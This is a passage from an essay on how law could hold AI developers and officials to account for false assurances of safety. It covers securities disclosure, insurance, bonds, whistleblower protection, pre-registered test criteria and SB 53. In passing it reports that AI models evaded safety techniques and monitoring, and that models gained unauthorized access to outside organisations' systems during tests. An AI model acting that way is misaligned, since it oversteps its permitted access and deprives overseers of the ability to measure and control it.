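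The state's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Californian cities and counties used the same legal theory against companies that promoted lead paint for homes in the first half of the twentieth century. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million. By then, the people who approved the advertisements were long gone, so the prospect of such a payment can hardly have influenced them.

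### What Anthropic told its investors

Securities law gives a company reason to describe dangers that its advertising might leave out. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which runs to more than 250 pages.

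When a company first sells shares to the public, it is liable if its prospectus contains an important false statement or omits an important fact needed to keep it from misleading. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If it sold $50 billion of shares and the price halved when a hidden danger came to light, investors could claim up to $25 billion. They would find it much harder to argue that the company had misled them if the prospectus had described the danger.

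The company therefore has reason both to promise growth, which raises the share price, and to disclose risk, which helps it keep the money it raises if something goes wrong. The disclosure may do it little harm, because every prospectus contains a long list of risks and Anthropic's leaders had already given most of these warnings in public.

Even this law allows for sincere error. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed it, for example that it never consulted a lawyer. Courts might treat "We believe our models are safe" the same way. Investors would have to show that the company had done too little to find out, or had ignored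 what it found.

Some of Anthropic's warnings would make a later all-clear awkward. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, writes that the prospectus also discloses that four models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. If an executive later announced that the danger had passed, investors could ask what had changed since the company wrote the prospectus.

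The prospectus is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Most of its warnings describe what "could" or "may" happen and give no probability. A careful lawyer would include a warning about extinction whether the company put the risk at 0.1% or 20%. Ortutay also notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety, so the warnings are not entirely against its interest.

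Securities law compensates investors for losses on their shares, but strangers injured by an AI system have to rely on ordinary liability.

### Liability, insurance and bonds

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, but they cannot collect more than the developer owns. In the earlier example of a developer worth $1 trillion that causes $100 trillion of harm, victims could recover at most 1% of their losses, and the threat of a judgment larger than $1 trillion would not make the company any more careful.

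Insurance could add to what victims can collect, but Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a tiny loss by comparison, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

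Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer would lose money if the developer's all-clear were wrong. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover. An insurer that saw a 1% chance each year of paying out in full would charge at least $100 million a year, and one that saw a 0.01% chance might charge little more than $1 million. A developer that announced an end to the danger while still paying the higher price would have to explain why its insurer disagreed. The price would not settle whether the danger had passed, because insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from and would ignore any damage beyond the $10 billion.

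American nuclear insurance offers a partial model. Each reactor operator has to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their reactors. AI developers in a similar scheme would have a reason to challenge one another's all-clears. But the law also limits the nuclear industry's liability to roughly the amount covered, so operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

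A bond is money that a company hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its promise. American coal companies have to post one before they start surface mining, and they get it back after they restore the land. Some states let large companies guarantee their own clean-up costs instead, and those guarantees looked doubtful when several of the companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. For the same reason, an AI developer's bond would need to be held by someone else.

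A developer could post a bond when it gives an all-clear and forfeit it if a later event showed the all-clear was wrong, though no bond could be large enough to pay for a global catastrophe. For example, it might lose $5 billion if a model it had called contained broke into an outside system within two years. If the developer saw a 10% chance of this, the bond would cost it $500 million on average, which it could weigh against the benefits of making the announcement.

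The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using lawsuits over small accidents in a similar way. Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, he would have courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer took a much larger risk. If an accident did $50 million of harm, and the same conduct had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion, the developer would owe another $10 billion on top of the $50 million.

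Punitive damages of $10 billion would bring the developer's costs closer to the public's, but a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. The award would also be 200 times the actual harm, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. Legislators would probably have to create a new kind of penalty.

### Protection for employees who speak up

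Employees are often the first to know that an all-clear is unjustified. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

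If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of serious dangers that are legal. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, and these provisions don't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. European rules go further, and since August 2026 have protected people who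 report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, an employee who exposed a deception of investors would receive at least $100 million if the SEC collected $1 billion. Under SB 53, 30% of the maximum penalty would be only $300,000, which might not make up for a lost career at a frontier developer.

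A written warning can also defeat the good-faith exception, because an executive whom a safety researcher has told that a test is flawed will find it harder to argue that he relied on it reasonably. The emails that OpenAI's employees sent before the Hugging Face attack are this kind of evidence. Executives who understand this may discourage staff from putting their doubts in writing.

### Criteria fixed in advance

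A court can judge an all-clear more easily if the developer said beforehand what would justify it. The developer could specify the test, the number of attempts, and the score that would rule out release. If it then released a model that had reached that score, it could not easily claim that the result was never meant to count. In the earlier example, where a team repeated unwelcome tests, a flawed model had about a 75% chance of approval. A rule that only the first result counts would have reduced this to 37%.

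Medical research suggests that such rules could have a large effect. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials, funded by a US government institute, of heart disease treatments. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure publicly before they saw the results, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

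An AI developer can still rewrite its criteria before it has to apply them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version of its safety framework without that firm promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company promised to publish regular risk reports, and said it would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

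Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Kaplan's argument is serious, but a company under commercial pressure would also find it very convenient. Nine months later Anthropic did delay its next training run, so it could still hold back without the old promise, but outsiders could no longer say in advance when it would have to.

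SB 53 only partly addresses this problem. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but not for weakening it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A stronger law could apply weaker criteria only to models whose training had not begun when the criteria changed. However, developers would then have to follow badly drawn rules for longer, and they might write vaguer ones knowing that changes would be difficult.

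### Would penalties produce silence?

The main objection to all these penalties is that people may respond by saying less. One reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that any statement about catastrophic risk might later count as misleading, so companies would be safest saying nothing about it. The reader thought this problem would be worst for views that contradicted prevailing opinion.

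Severe penalties for a false all-clear can lead experts to resign, as happened in Italy. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes near the city of L'Aquila, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency told a television interviewer that there was no danger. His reasoning, that the tremors were releasing energy, was scientifically unsound. A week later a major earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The head of the national commission on major risks and several colleagues promptly resigned in protest. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

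Silence is a partial success at preventing false all-clears, because a developer that says nothing gives customers and regulators no false reason to relax. But the developer may also keep quiet about dangers and good evidence of safety that others could use.

Penalties can also produce too many warnings. California has required businesses since the 1980s to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A business can be fined for a missing warning but seldom suffers for an unnecessary one, so warnings have appeared in car parks, hotels and coffee shops, and many Californians ignore them. If AI developers faced penalties only for being too reassuring, they might attach a warning of catastrophe to every model, and nobody could tell from the warnings which models were dangerous.

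A duty to report specific facts could prevent both problems. Each time a large developer makes a major release, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These requirements make it harder for a developer to stay silent, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, so a developer can still report a weak test in vague terms.

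It is easier to prove that a company failed to publish a report than that it published a misleading one. Anyone can check whether a document has been published, whereas a court might need months of expert testimony to decide whether a statement about risk was reasonable. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

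The duty also has to cover the right events. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control by itself counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover OpenAI's hack in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that a month after the hack came to light, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

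Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may also lead some developers to avoid rigorous tests. They suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also propose that developers pay a deposit, returned in stages as they report in good faith. These measures don't help if a developer never looks for the danger, so the law would also have to require certain tests. Regulators could ask for precise figures, such as how many times in 1,000 attempts a model evaded its monitoring.

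### Officials who give the all-clear

Few of these penalties apply to governments. SB 53 covers developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The FTC polices businesses, and Curi notes that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the government's Super Intelligence Force. He may be strict with companies, but he would be unlikely to criticize an all-clear from his own task force.

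American law also generally prevents people from suing the federal government for misrepresentation. After the World Trade Center attack, residents and rescue workers separately sued Christine Todd Whitman and other officials personally over their statements about the air. A federal appeals court rejected both cases. In the rescue workers' case, the judges feared that officials who faced personal liability might "default to silence" when the public urgently needed information.

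Courts can sometimes overturn a decision to drop a precaution. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not given adequate reasons for scrapping a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency that lifted a compulsory AI test would also have to explain why, and a court could strike down the decision if the explanation ignored important evidence. But courts cannot review the president's own decisions in this way, and they cannot restore a rule that never existed. This remedy is therefore largely unavailable for both the White House Accord and President Trump's revocation of the Biden order.

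Whistleblower law also protects most federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Staff of the intelligence agencies have separate and generally weaker protections. This gap matters for AI because the director of the NSA decides which models need special handling.

Criteria fixed in advance are more promising, because they can constrain a government even if nobody can fine it. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had appropriate safeguards for Mythos 5, outsiders had no published standard to judge his decision by. If the department had announced its conditions when it imposed the ban, members of Congress and journalists could have asked which ones Anthropic had met. An official could still ignore or change the conditions, but would have to do so in public.
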